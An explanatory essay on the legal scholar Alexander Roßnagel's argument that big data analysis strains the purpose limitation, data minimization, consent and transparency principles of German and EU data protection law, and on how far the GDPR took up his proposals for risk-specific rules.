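# Alexander Roßnagel on Big Data, Purpose Limitation and Data Minimization

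## Who is Alexander Roßnagel, and which legal principles does he say big data strains?

Alexander Roßnagel is a German scholar of technology law. He was a professor at the University of Kassel for many years and now heads the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse. Since 2013 he has argued, alone and with co-authors, that big data analysis undercuts the principles of European data protection law. Big data analysis is, roughly, the fast statistical analysis of very large and mixed data sets to find patterns and make predictions, often without a fixed question at the start. He sees it straining transparency, consent, purpose limitation and necessity, along with an older German principle, *Datensparsamkeit* (data economy). He wants lawmakers to keep these principles and add rules that match the risk.

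Roßnagel worked on reforming data protection law well before big data became a common term. In 2001 he wrote a report on modernizing the law for the federal interior ministry with the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Hansjürgen Garstka, then Berlin's data protection commissioner. He later became spokesman of Forum Privatheit, an interdisciplinary German research network on privacy and self-determination in digital life. The Hessian parliament elected him commissioner for data protection and freedom of information on 10 December 2020. According to Forum Privatheit's *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020), his main aim in the post was to get data protection built into information systems from the start, an approach known as privacy by design.

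Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970, and Roßnagel and the president of the state parliament held a ceremony to mark its anniversary, according to Hessischer Landtag's *Feierlicher Festakt im Hessischen Landtag* (2022). From 16 May to 31 December 2024 he also chaired the conference of Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). An organization chart dated 20 August 2026 still lists him as head of the Hessian office (HBDI, 2026; the initials stand for his German title). In that post he has enforced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he had sharply criticized as a professor.

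### The main texts

Three texts matter most after the 2001 report, and Roßnagel wrote only the first of them alone. That article, "Big Data – Small Privacy?", begins on page 562 of the 2013 volume of the *Zeitschrift für Datenschutz*, a German data protection journal. It sets out the conflict between big data and the existing principles, including the danger that analysts can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. In early 2015, Helbing (2015), writing on big data and purpose limitation in another law journal, cited it alongside half a dozen other German articles on the subject.

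Roßnagel's longest treatment is the 2016 book *Datenschutzrecht 2016 „Smart“ genug für die Zukunft?*, written with Geminn, Silke Jandt and Philipp Richter, which asks whether data protection law is "smart" enough for the future. Roßnagel signed the preface in May 2016, weeks after the EU had adopted the GDPR, and this timing explains much of the book. Germany's federal data protection act dated from 1977 and the European directive from 1995, and lawmakers had made only piecemeal changes to them since. The book examines whether the old principles could still protect people against connected cars, smart homes, health wearables and big data, where the gaps lay, and whether the new regulation closed them. It concentrates on private companies and deals with the state only in passing. It concludes that the new conditions called every part of the existing scheme of protection into question, although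 the law still worked well where the situation was clear, the parties few and the purposes limited.

In August 2017, Roßnagel, Friedewald and colleagues (2017) responded to political attacks on data economy (*Datensparsamkeit*) in *Datensparsamkeit oder Datenreichtum?*, a policy paper by ten Forum Privatheit researchers. Angela Merkel, then chancellor, had told her party's congress in December 2016 that data economy belonged in the last century. Less than three weeks earlier, her deputy, Sigmar Gabriel, had called for a final farewell to the classic notion of data protection, which he understood as a command to minimize data and so roughly the opposite of big data's business model. In June 2017, a digital policy network within Merkel's party added that data economy could no longer be the general guideline because it reduced the chances for new products and services. Roßnagel and his colleagues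 replied that the politicians had misunderstood the principle, which concerns the link between data and persons, not the quantity of data.

Roßnagel wrote most of this work with co-authors, so "Roßnagel's position" often means one he shares with them. The texts are in German, and the quotations here are translated into English.

### The right behind the rules

The name "data protection" is slightly misleading. As HBDI (2023) explained in an introduction to the Hessian data protection act, the law protects people whose data others process, not the data. The judgment that shaped German thinking on the subject shows most clearly what the law protects them from.

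On 15 December 1983, during a heated public dispute over a planned census, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that data protection has constitutional rank. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has no article on data protection. The court therefore derived a right to informational self-determination from the general right of personality, which it bases on the free development of the personality (Article 2) and human dignity (Article 1). This right lets individuals decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their own personal data. *Datenschutz im Zeitalter von Big Data* (Dix 2016) gives the same derivation as Roßnagel, so this much is common ground among German data protection lawyers.

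The court reasoned that people who cannot tell with reasonable confidence what others know about them may lose the freedom to plan and decide for themselves. It gave the example that someone who expects the authorities to register attendance at a demonstration, and fears trouble as a result, may stay at home. That harms both the person and a democracy that depends on citizens who are willing to take part.

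Another part of the judgment bears more directly on big data. German courts had previously based the level of protection for information on the sphere of life it came from (intimate, private or social). The constitutional judges gave this up because computers can link and process any item with any other. They held that no piece of data is trivial under automated processing. An address or a shopping receipt may be harmless in one use and revealing in another. If that is right, a law that sorts data by how sensitive they look will miss much of the danger, so the law has to govern what people do with the data. The court therefore emphasized purpose, which it required to be clear, precise and specific to the field in question.

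The right applies first of all to the state, which needs a statute before it can collect or use anyone's data without their agreement. Fundamental rights do not bind companies directly, but the state has a duty to protect citizens from one another, and it carries out that duty through data protection statutes. In the Kassel study, Roßnagel and colleagues take the strong view, citing the 2013 article, that any handling of personal data without the person's agreement interferes with a fundamental right and so always needs justification, whether a public authority or a private firm does it.

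European law reaches a similar result through an explicit text. Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since December 2009, gives everyone a right to the protection of personal data concerning them. Others may process such data only fairly, for specified purposes, and with either the person's consent or another legitimate basis in law. People also have a right to see the data and have errors corrected. Because the purpose requirement is part of the Charter, it ranks above ordinary legislation. Limits on the right must be necessary and proportionate. Roßnagel and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that the EU's Court of Justice has asked in several judgments whether the processing at issue was "strictly necessary".

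### Article 5 of the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, turns these rights into practical rules. It covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person. It does not cover anonymous data, which nobody can link to a person with reasonable effort. Article 5 lists the principles that every controller (the organization that decides why and how to process the data) must follow. The first requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. Transparency means that people can learn who processes which of their data and why.

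Purpose limitation (*Zweckbindung* in German) requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Article 5 treats further processing for research, statistics or archiving in the public interest as compatible, subject to safeguards. Lawyers disagree about how much room these rules leave for big data.

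Under the next principle, data minimization, personal data must be adequate and relevant, and the controller may process only what the purpose requires. The remaining principles concern accuracy, storage time, security and the controller's duty to show that it complies.

German lawyers had long split minimization into two principles, a distinction that matters for Roßnagel. Under the principle of necessity (*Erforderlichkeit*), they take the purpose as given, and processing is unlawful if the controller could achieve that purpose equally well with less data or a milder form of processing. *Datensparsamkeit*, which stood in section 3a of the old federal act, applies earlier, to the choice of purpose and the design of the system. A telephone company that bills by the minute needs a record of every call, so the necessity principle allows the company to keep one. Under *Datensparsamkeit*, the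 company would also have to consider a flat rate, which requires no such record. The wording of data minimization in Article 5 is much closer to necessity than to *Datensparsamkeit*.

### Why everything hangs on the purpose

Data are necessary only in relation to a purpose, so nobody can say which data are needed until the purpose is fixed. Roßnagel and colleagues give the example of an online shop, which needs an address and a payment to fulfil an order. It does not need the customer's age, sex, browser fingerprint or previously visited pages, so it must not collect them. If the shop's stated purpose were instead to predict which customers will return their goods, it might need age and browsing history, though whether it has a legal basis for such predictions is a separate matter. And if the shop only wants to find out what its data might reveal, no item is clearly superfluous, because any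 of them could correlate with something useful.

The Kassel study argues that big data weakens the principle of necessity along with purpose limitation, because what is necessary depends on the purpose of processing. One example is connected everyday objects that record what happens around them so that their owners can use them as an extended memory. The principle still formally applies to these objects but excludes no data, because nobody can know what they will one day want to remember, and so all the data are necessary for a very long time.

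Transparency and consent also depend on a defined purpose, though less obviously. A company can tell people why it is collecting their data only if it knows, and consent is legally valid only if the person had the relevant information before giving it. Other scholars also trace the problem to purpose. In *Big Data und der Grundsatz der Zweckbindung im Datenschutzrecht*, a 2019 Frankfurt dissertation, Kring attributes the tension with big data to the requirement to name a purpose when collecting data and to stick to it afterwards.

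### What counts as big data

Roßnagel and colleagues speak of big data only when four features come together, each with an English label beginning with v. The quantity of data is enormous (volume). The data come in inconsistent formats and without a common structure (variety), for instance as emails, location records, online purchases and readings from fitness bands. Analysts can process them at high speed (velocity), and the result is valuable to whoever commissioned it (value). Companies had already kept huge data warehouses for years, but analysts needed so much time and effort to organize the contents that much of the information stayed hidden. Cloud computing and software such as Apache Hadoop made big data analysis possible by spreading the work over many computers running in parallel.

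Big data's value comes mostly from correlations. Analysts compare a person with many others who share some of the same characteristics, and estimate how likely the person is to have a characteristic missing from their data. For example, they can estimate Facebook users' political views from what they "like". Causes are usually much harder to establish, but a company placing an advertisement or a campaign looking for persuadable voters can act without knowing them.

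Such predictions can be wrong about any given person. The authors mention 85 percent as a typical level of probability, which leaves a 15 percent chance of the opposite outcome. That is good enough for an advertiser, who only has to be right in most cases. In the authors' view, the police have to be right in every case, because a false match may put an innocent person in jail and a missed one may allow an attack, and big data alone cannot guarantee that accuracy.

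The heavy computing also tends to happen before anyone applies the results to a particular individual. A large analysis yields a few statistical indicators, for example that people with characteristics A and B tend to have characteristic C. An ordinary computer, or a person who knows the rule, can then apply them to somebody. According to the Kassel study, this explains the common misconception that big data has nothing to do with personal data. Applying the indicators may need no big data technology, but they would not exist without the earlier analysis.

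Many of these analyses begin with a definite question, such as where an epidemic will spread or how a district will vote. But pattern recognition also lets analysts examine data without any hypothesis and obtain, as the authors put it, answers without a question. Analysts who work this way discover what the data are good for at the end, whereas Article 5 requires the controller to specify the purpose when collecting them.

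## Why does he think big data analysis conflicts with these principles?

This difference in timing is the core of Roßnagel's argument, because most of the other protections depend on a purpose fixed in advance. In 2016, Roßnagel and colleagues cited his 2013 article for the danger of re-identification and for the claim that users of big data stockpile data and keep deriving new purposes from the results. Roßnagel and his three co-authors developed the detailed argument for each principle together in the Kassel study.

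### Purpose and necessity

People reveal different things in different roles, for example as patients and as employees, and purpose limitation helps them keep those roles separate. Big data analysis gets much of its value from combining data from these different roles. When the data are personal, Roßnagel and colleagues consider this a clear breach of purpose limitation in most cases. They concede that this danger existed before big data, but think faster and easier linking makes it much greater.

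With connected devices, the conflict starts even earlier, when the data is collected. A device meant to extend its owner's senses, for example by serving as an extended memory, has to record everything around it. Its maker can state a purpose, but perhaps only one so broad that it justifies almost any recording. The authors therefore wonder whether the clear and precise purpose that the Constitutional Court demanded in 1983 is still the right test. They also expect people to find new uses for the recordings. If logs from everyday objects can be used to reconstruct what happened at home or at work, a relative, an employer or a court may press people to hand them over, for a purpose nobody had in mind when the device made them.

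What data is necessary depends on the purpose, so the necessity requirement weakens as the purpose becomes less definite. Even a company with a definite purpose will find it hard to delete data early when its service relies on data from other services and keeps updating the picture it builds from that data.

The authors see the starkest contrast with data economy, since "big data" and "data economy" are opposites even in name. That conclusion is a little hasty if, as Roßnagel and others insisted in 2017, the principle is about the link between data and persons. An enormous data set is then harmless as long as nobody can trace it to anyone. But the 2016 study gives reasons to doubt that pseudonyms (substitutes for names) will prevent such tracing. Data-mining software can recognize people by their gait from pressure-sensitive floor panels, and a system that tracks pseudonymous users inside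 a building may reveal their identities through their favorite spots.

Roßnagel and colleagues think that existing law already forbids most big data analyses of personal data, and that the main problem is an "enforcement deficit" rather than the rules themselves. At least some companies did take the law into account, though. Helbing (2015), in *Big Data und der datenschutzrechtliche Grundsatz der Zweckbindung*, cites a representative survey in which 48 percent of companies in Germany named data protection rules as an obstacle to their big data projects.

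If companies break a workable rule, the obvious answer is better supervision. But supervision will not help when narrowing a device's purpose would make the device useless, and lawmakers then have to decide whether they want the device at all. Much of the study's evidence against purpose limitation concerns this second kind of conflict, and it comes more from smart devices than from big data analysis as such.

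### Transparency and consent

People can pay attention to only so much, which the authors call a subjective limit on transparency. If every sensor triggered a notice, people would get hundreds a day while doing ordinary chores. Nobody would put up with that, and compulsory notices would make people less attentive. Many everyday objects also lack a suitable screen for a notice.

The objective limits arise because the significance of data often becomes clear only after collection. When a reading is collected, it is often unclear whether it relates to a person. It may look irrelevant and become important only when somebody merges it with many others, and by then there is no way to notify the person. Even the people running the analysis tools often cannot tell which data they are using.

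The right to see one's own data does not solve this. When Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, asked Facebook for his data, he received more than 1,200 pages. Someone who asked the operator of a sensor network might get raw readings and statistical patterns that mean little outside the application. The operator would also have to keep everything it had recorded in case somebody asked, so transparency would conflict with data minimization.

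Roßnagel and colleagues rule out asking people for consent before a big data analysis, because it may cover millions of people and the analyst usually does not know who they are. Companies that know their users can ask, but they tend to do so in general terms that users must accept to get the service. Users who depend on the service are hardly free to refuse, and many agree without scrutinizing the request. German lawmakers had meant consent to be the exception and statutory permission the rule, but the authors argue that in practice companies increasingly rely on consent. Statutes can specify who is responsible, which data they may process and for what purpose, whereas with consent these limits often stay unclear or serve only the company.

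Even free and informed consent covers only the person who gives it. Analysts estimate missing traits from similar people, so one person's freely given data become a risk for others who have kept theirs private. Refusing to share therefore protects people less than they might think. The right to have errors corrected does not help much either, because a probability computed from correct data is not false. The lack of consent from people whose traits are estimated seems a stronger objection to relying on consent than the number of requests, because better software might let people handle far more requests but could not let one person consent for another.

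The authors' main example of what such profiles allow is the 2012 US presidential campaign. Campaigners calculated how each voter would probably vote, how, and how easily, they might change that voter's mind, and which friends on social networks would make good messengers. They then concentrated on the voters they were likely to persuade. The Constitutional Court feared self-censorship in 1983, and Roßnagel and colleagues argue that big data adds direct interference with particular decisions, timed for the moment when a person is least likely to resist. The campaign is good evidence that people have tried this on a large scale, but the authors give no figure for how many votes it changed.

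### Two problems with anonymity

Data protection law does not cover anonymous data, so a company can avoid all these duties by anonymizing its data first. The authors think this leaves people exposed in two ways.

The more familiar danger is re-identification. Whether data are anonymous depends as much on who holds them as on what they contain. Under the old federal act, data counted as anonymous if the company holding them could link them to a person only with disproportionate effort, even with the extra knowledge it could reasonably obtain. Big data analysis reduces that effort because it gives the company more sources that might contain the information needed to identify someone, and more computing power to search them.

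Helbing, who is otherwise more relaxed about big data, gives an example. A retailer deletes names, bank details and email addresses from its sales records. The date and contents of a shopping basket may still be distinctive enough for the retailer to match them easily to its archives, and so to a customer. Data that are anonymous when a company collects them can also become personal later, without being altered, because the company has learned more. Roßnagel and colleagues found hardly any rules that provided for this.

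Their other worry would remain even if nobody could ever re-identify anyone. Suppose an anonymous analysis finds that people with certain easily visible features have an 85 percent probability of being unreliable employees. An employer who knows this statistic notices the features in a job interview and concludes that the applicant is unreliable. No computer has processed any data about the applicant. The employer mentally links the statistic to a person only at the end, whereas a classic profile starts with a person and gathers data about them.

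The authors give no head count, but of 1,000 people with these features, about 850 would be unreliable and 150 would not. An employer who rejected all of them would misjudge about 150 people. No file on these people would exist, so they could not ask to see their data, and they could not have the statistic corrected because it would be accurate for the group. They could try to get rid of the features before the interview, and the authors worry about this pressure to conform.

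The hiring case is hypothetical, but the authors find the same structure in predictive policing, which several German states were testing at the time. The software forecasts where and when burglaries will happen, and a common defense is that it processes no personal data. Roßnagel and colleagues accept that this is formally correct, but a patrol that arrives at the predicted place and time will still transfer the suspicion to whoever fits the forecast.

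The authors admit that people have always judged strangers by their appearance, and data protection law has mostly left such judgments alone. This made sense because a person without technical aids knows little and forgets much of it, and hardly anyone can prove what an interviewer was thinking. But big data analysis can now give the interviewer indicators that are visible at a glance and seem to carry the authority of mathematics, so the judgment is no longer so harmless. It is still just as hard to prove what the interviewer was thinking, and authorities could hardly enforce a ban on using the indicators.

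It would be easier to control the analysis that produces these results, but the authors found few legal rules for doing so. The old federal act had a special rule for market and opinion research that let researchers pass on results only in anonymous form. This does not protect people when the anonymous result is itself the danger. The rule also did not limit who could do such research or what they could ask. It covered only research that used recognized scientific methods, but the authors point out that good methods are better at finding ways to influence people.

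### Why others think the principles still work

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDSB in German) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data and advises them on new laws. In November 2015, about half a year before Roßnagel signed the preface to the Kassel study, Giovanni Buttarelli, then the Supervisor, issued the opinion *Bewältigung der Herausforderungen in Verbindung mit Big Data* (2015). He wrote that the question is how to apply data protection law to big data, not whether to apply it. Some supporters of big data had called for exceptions to purpose limitation and data economy. Buttarelli insisted that both remain key principles, though he wanted to add newer ones such as privacy by design. Roßnagel also wants to keep the principles and add to them, so the two disagree mainly about how much the existing ones can still achieve.

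On transparency, the EDSB wanted organizations to disclose more without waiting for requests. People should learn which data a company has observed or inferred about them, where the data came from and the logic behind its predictions. Where trade secrets prevent this, trusted experts could examine the system instead. Companies should give the most important information when someone has to make a decision, for instance before installing an app that reads their location, and put the details elsewhere. This reasonably addresses the problem of attention, because people would not have to read everything at once. It does less about the problem of timing, because, as Buttarelli himself noted, organizations may not yet know the later uses when they obtain the data.

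He also pointed out that companies do not always need consent. In borderline cases, an unconditional right to opt out could fairly balance a company's interests and a person's control over their data. That partly answers the argument about millions of unknown people, since companies would not have to ask them all in advance. But people can opt out only if they know that someone is processing their data, and an analyst who does not know who they are will struggle to tell them. The EDSB conceded that very few people use even their existing rights to see and correct their data.

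Helbing gives the more detailed answer on purpose limitation. He relies on a 2013 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of Europe's national data protection authorities. The European directive then in force, like Article 5 of the GDPR, prohibited only uses incompatible with the original purpose, so some new uses are possible. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely the purposes are related, what people could expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences will be, and which safeguards the company has put in place. Helbing concludes that strong safeguards can justify even a large or surprising change of purpose.

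His first case is a retail chain that merges its sales records with website visits, activity on its Facebook pages and mentions of its brands on Twitter. The chain looks for general patterns and uses them to choose shop locations or rearrange its product range. Helbing thinks this can be lawful even if customers did not foresee it and cannot object. The chain would have to have a separate team or an outside firm run the analysis in a separate system, forbid anyone to link the data back to customers, and have an independent party check compliance. Lawyers call this functional separation, and the EDSB also recommended it for organizations that only want to find trends and correlations.

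Personalized advertising is a harder case. A company might survey a small group of consenting customers, look for "statistical twins" among its other customers and infer their tastes. Helbing would allow this if the company explains it clearly, lets people object and splits the work between two contractors. The first would analyze the data under customer numbers instead of names and find, say, that customer 123 probably likes product X. The second would receive this result, get only the customer's number and contact details from the company, and send the brochure. Helbing bases his flexible reading on the Working Party, but it seems to reject this application, which is one of his two main ones. He acknowledges that it apparently took a stricter view, under which approaching people individually almost always requires their consent.

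The retail case is a partial answer to Roßnagel's argument. If Helbing is right, joining data from many contexts doesn't necessarily breach purpose limitation, as long as the company wants only general patterns and takes the safeguards seriously. His approach also handles re-identification better. He complains that lawyers usually discuss such cases by asking whether the data are personal, and he cites Roßnagel's 2013 article as one example. As a result, he says, either everything is allowed or almost nothing is. A test that takes safeguards into account allows for degrees of risk.

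It does not justify collecting data without a purpose. The Working Party held that a phrase such as "future investigations" is too vague when a company first collects the data, and Helbing builds on its reading. According to Kring's dissertation, big data applications can at best state an unspecific purpose at the start. A company that gathers data just to see what they might reveal would therefore still fail to specify an adequate purpose at collection, however good its later safeguards are.

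Functional separation does not protect the rejected applicants in the hiring example either. It prevents anyone from using the analyzed data for decisions about the people they came from. The applicants may never have been in the data set, and the employer may have read the result in a newspaper. Helbing's statistical twins are closer to the applicants' position, since the company infers their tastes from what other people said. He regards the harm as usually slight, and for advertising he may be right, since a customer who is wrongly profiled gets little worse than an unwanted brochure. In the job interview, the applicant loses a job because of the same kind of inference, and neither Helbing nor the EDSB explains how the existing principles would stop an employer from drawing it.

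## What rules did he propose, and did the GDPR adopt them?

Roßnagel and his co-authors proposed specific rules for the riskiest kinds of processing. The GDPR contains some of what they asked for, notably a duty to build data protection into systems, but few rules aimed at particular risks. In Germany he also had to defend the old principles, because in 2016 and 2017 Merkel, Gabriel and the digital policy network in Merkel's party were calling for an end to the principle of data economy.

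### The defense of data economy

Many politicians feared that strict rules would put German companies at a disadvantage to American ones. In their 2017 reply, Roßnagel and colleagues explained how data economy limits the link between data and people.

As they describe it, the principle has three steps. A controller must not use personal data if the system can work without them. Otherwise, the controller must keep their use to a minimum, for example by restricting and monitoring access. It must also delete, anonymize or pseudonymize the data as early as possible. A website that has to keep out minors, for instance, needs proof that a visitor is an adult but not a date of birth, and the German identity card can already provide that proof without revealing the date.

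On this reading, data economy does not stand in the way of analyzing weather, machines or traffic, or even the course of diseases, as long as nobody can trace the data to a person. The authors see a conflict in four uses:

- Tracking follows one person's movements, communication or browsing over time.
- Scoring uses many features of a person to put a number on one characteristic.
- Personalizing gathers as many features of a person as possible to answer various questions about them, such as which advertisements would interest them.
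- Profiling combines characteristics from different areas of someone's life into a lasting picture, which a company can use again and again.

This is a better answer to Merkel than to Gabriel. Merkel's examples included medicine and mobility, where anonymous data often suffice. But Gabriel had spoken of big data's business model, and the four uses are the business model of companies that depend on targeted advertising. The authors admit that data economy hurts companies that collect more data than their contracts require in order to predict and influence behavior. They add only that the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that collect data from people in Europe.

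The reply also depends on anonymization, which the authors concede is getting harder as analysis improves. In 2017, methods for computing on encrypted data were still far from practical use. Companies rarely used differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals in the results, although Apple had begun using it.

The paper also argues that politicians could not abolish data economy, because processing that interferes with a fundamental right must be proportionate and therefore limited to what is necessary. Changing the EU Charter would require unanimity. In Germany, proportionality is part of the constitutional core that even a two-thirds majority cannot amend.

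This is a strong argument for the necessity principle but a weaker one for the wider duty to choose purposes and systems that need less data, because proportionality does not obviously oblige a telephone company to offer a flat rate.

Roßnagel and his colleagues acknowledge that statistics can harm people even when anonymization succeeds, because companies may rely on discriminatory features or treat all members of a group alike. They place these problems outside data protection law and see them as no reason to give up data economy. That position is reasonable in itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the Kassel study of the year before, which Roßnagel and Christian Geminn also co-wrote. In 2016 they treated forecasts of a group's behavior and attitudes as a danger and wanted lawmakers to address it, but in 2017 they counted such forecasts among the benefits that anonymous data can deliver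 without any problem.

### The proposals of 2016

Several of the study's ideas, including duties for manufacturers and some protection for anonymous data, go back to the 2001 report Roßnagel wrote with Pfitzmann and Garstka. Most proposals address a particular weakness in the old rules.

Statutory permissions in German law usually specify who may process whose data and for what purpose. This approach fails for connected cars, because owners, drivers, passengers, manufacturers, garages and insurers are all involved with the data in changing roles. Roßnagel and colleagues therefore propose additional permissions based on a technology and its risks. Operators would need stronger safeguards for greater risks. They would have to publish a plan for these safeguards and prove that they follow it, perhaps through certification.

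Roßnagel and his co-authors reject any general softening of purpose limitation. If a device needs a very broad purpose to work, they want the legislature to decide whether to allow it. The legislature could then set a broad purpose for that application alone and compensate with other safeguards, such as more transparency, an effective right to object or technical protection. For a device that extends a person's memory by recording constantly, it would have to decide openly whether the benefit justifies the recording. Ordinary processing would stay under the strict rule.

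A separate proposal, also from 2001, concerns processing without targeted personal reference, where an operator has to handle personal data for technical reasons but has no interest in whom they concern. A device that reads radio tags, for example, picks up every tag in range and only afterwards separates the relevant ones from the rest. In such cases the operator could rely on a fairly broad technical purpose, but would have to keep the data to a minimum, use them for nothing else and delete them immediately afterwards. In return, it would not have to notify people in advance or let them inspect individual items during the brief storage, but would have to publish a description of the system. An operator that wanted the data for anything more would have to follow all the ordinary rules from the start.

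This is probably the most elegant of the proposals. It gets rid of notices that nobody would read and logs that an operator would keep only in case somebody asked for them. But it does little for big data analysis, because an operator that deletes the data immediately has nothing left to analyze, and one that keeps it for later must follow the ordinary rules.

The authors suggest software to address the problem of attention. Everyday objects would signal electronically that they are collecting data. A program trusted by the user, which the authors call an "alter ego", would read the privacy statement and give or refuse consent according to the user's settings. It would warn the user in doubtful cases, and could also object to processing or demand deletion. Manufacturers and service providers would have to supply the standard data formats and open interfaces that such agents need. An agent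 could handle hundreds of requests a day, but it could not assess a purpose that the company does not yet know.

A business that buys a system can only use the settings the manufacturer has built into it. The authors would therefore require manufacturers to check their products for data protection, warn of remaining risks and ship the products with privacy-friendly settings. For certain systems, manufacturers would also have to document these checks.

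They also want to limit consent. They suggest that lawmakers could rule it out in employment, let it expire after a time, or make companies disclose beforehand how they plan to market the data. For big data, they suggest that lawmakers define kinds of data for which nobody can validly consent to processing, because the results may harm others. Statutes could still allow the processing on conditions that protect those others.

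Four years later, Roßnagel had doubts about this. In *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung verbessern*, a book of proposed GDPR amendments from the consumer's point of view, Roßnagel and Geminn (2020) argued that companies often have other legal grounds for statistical analysis and that people can hardly foresee whom the results will hurt. They added that it would usually be disproportionate to expect people to give up services they urgently need for the sake of strangers. They concluded that protection for third parties has to start with the controller. For example, a company that relies on its own legitimate interests might have to weigh them against the interests of third parties as well as those of the people whose data it uses. This seems the better approach, since the company decides what happens to the statistics.

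The 2016 proposals on anonymous data are the boldest. Companies would have to assess how easily someone could re-identify the people in a data set, and parts of data protection law would apply to high-risk sets before anyone had been re-identified. Roßnagel and his co-authors acknowledge the obvious weakness that companies would be judging their own case, and suggest that the legislature itself define the risky types of data.

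Lawmakers would also decide which data must stay out of statistical analyses, even anonymous ones, and which questions analysts may not investigate. Market research associations would have to list forbidden topics in their code of conduct, above all those that would make it possible to influence people's decisions automatically or to select people in discriminatory ways. This could protect job applicants from being rejected because of a statistic, since it would stop the analysis that produces it. But the measure is drastic, because banning a question would also stop researchers who would have used the answer well. The authors leave most of the list to later debate.

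### The charge of risk neutrality

The GDPR adopted almost none of these risk-specific rules. The Kassel study accuses EU lawmakers of "risk neutrality" because the same general rules apply to buying rolls at a bakery and to compiling comprehensive personality profiles from a smart home. The authors also doubted that 50 articles of substantive law could replace the thousands of data protection provisions in German law.

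According to its recitals, the GDPR is technology-neutral so that companies cannot escape it by switching techniques. General rules also need less updating and are less likely to block new inventions. Roßnagel and Geminn (2024), in *Moving Data Protection Forward*, accept much of this reasoning. They want rules for technical functions that pose particular risks, such as tracking, facial recognition, profiling and scoring, but not for individual products.

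Their model is the EU regulation on eCall, the automatic emergency call system in new cars. The regulation requires carmakers to provide certain data protection functions without prescribing the technology, and the authorities check compliance when they approve the cars.

The distinction between products and functions answers much of the objection, because a rule on profiling will still apply when the software changes. The 2016 study was less careful about this. Its list of possible subjects for special rules included cloud computing and wearables, and rules tied to those might well have become outdated sooner.

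"Risk neutrality" is also a slight exaggeration. The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data such as health data, and the Kassel study calls the article on automated decisions one of the few risk-based provisions. By 2024 Roßnagel and Geminn were calling the GDPR "too risk-neutral". They objected that it takes risk into account to reduce companies' obligations, while the principles and people's rights stay much the same however great the risk.

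Two of their amendments show what graded rules could look like. Under the first, a business such as the bakery, which processes data only in ways its customers expect, would not have to inform them unless they ask. This relief would not apply if the business passed the data on, used it for direct marketing or built profiles. The second concerns data processing for purely personal or household purposes, which the GDPR now exempts completely. Some of the GDPR's rules would apply where such processing poses greater risks to others, as a smart home full of sensors might.

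### What the GDPR says about purpose, profiling and design

EU lawmakers did nearly the opposite of what Roßnagel proposed for purpose limitation. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the original purpose. These factors are based on the Working Party's 2013 opinion, on which Helbing also based his more permissive reading.

Roßnagel and his colleagues welcomed such guidance in principle but thought these factors were so broad that a company could use them to justify almost anything. German statutes used to settle which new uses needed separate permission. Under the GDPR, the company judges its own plans first, and a court may correct it years later. That judgment depends heavily on how narrowly the company defined its original purpose, and the company has an incentive to define it broadly. Roßnagel and his colleagues wanted Europe's data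 protection authorities to work out typical cases of compatible and incompatible use.

They read the GDPR's special treatment of statistics narrowly. If every use of statistical methods counted as a "statistical purpose", credit scoring and targeted advertising would qualify, and purpose limitation would lose its effect. They therefore exclude big data analyses from this special treatment when companies use the results to make decisions about individuals. Their reading is convincing because the GDPR expressly keeps purpose limitation.

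They claim, less convincingly, that a company whose new purpose fails the test could rely on any of the GDPR's general legal grounds instead. Article 6(4) mentions only consent and certain laws as alternatives to the test.

The amendment Roßnagel and Geminn later proposed is surprisingly modest, given how much they disliked this provision. In their list of 33 changes, they would only add to the provision that companies must pay particular attention to the consequences for children. Elsewhere in the 2020 book, they consider a stronger clarification, under which some reuse of data as material for self-learning systems would be incompatible with the original purpose.

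The rules on profiling changed little from the 1995 directive. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. It covers only the decision, so companies can still compile the profile. According to the Kassel study, Article 22 does not cover the profiles that Google, Amazon and Facebook create for personalized services, and it covers big data only where companies use it for scoring.

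The study had called for much more extensive rules on scoring. It backed a bill by the German Greens that would have kept addresses, social network data, nationality, sex and disability out of credit scores. The bill would also have given people a right to learn how much weight each category of data carried, but not the formula itself.

Roßnagel and Geminn later proposed deleting the word "solely" from Article 22, so that the article would also cover cases where a person merely approves a computer's suggestion. This could make a real difference, because a company can easily put a human at the end of an automated process. It would probably not help the applicant whose interviewer has only read a statistic, since no computer processes that applicant's data. They would also drop the exception for contracts, give people a right to an explanation, and allow predictions of behavior only if the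 data demonstrably matter under a recognized statistical method.

Of Roßnagel's proposals, data protection by design came closest to being adopted. Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build the data protection principles into their systems and to choose default settings that process only the data necessary for each purpose. Roßnagel and his colleagues call this progress. They even see something like the old principle of data economy in it, because it makes minimization a goal of system design.

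But the duty applies to controllers, not manufacturers, and controllers may take cost and the state of the art into account. The rule on defaults is also weak, because if a company's purpose requires all the data it can get, the default setting may collect all of them. The study therefore predicted that Article 25 would have hardly any practical effect on smart devices and big data.

The later amendments address these weaknesses. Manufacturers would have to design products so that their customers can comply with the law, an idea Roßnagel and Geminn took from the conference of German data protection authorities. Default settings would depend on what the service needs to function, so a company could no longer justify collecting everything by choosing a purpose that requires it.

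They would also add a principle of "data avoidance" to Article 5, requiring systems "geared towards the goal to process as few personal data as possible". In effect, they concede that the 2017 paper claimed too much when it cited Article 5 as proof that European law already required data economy.

### From rejection to repair

Roßnagel's view of the GDPR as a whole has become more favorable. In February 2016, two months before the regulation was adopted, Roßnagel (2016) told the Bundestag's Digital Agenda committee that it left member states too much leeway for the law to be uniform. The Kassel study concluded that the GDPR achieved none of its own goals and, on balance, lowered the level of protection in Germany. The study still recommended that Germany use its leeway, in what it counted as 70 opening clauses, to pass the risk-specific rules that the EU had left out.

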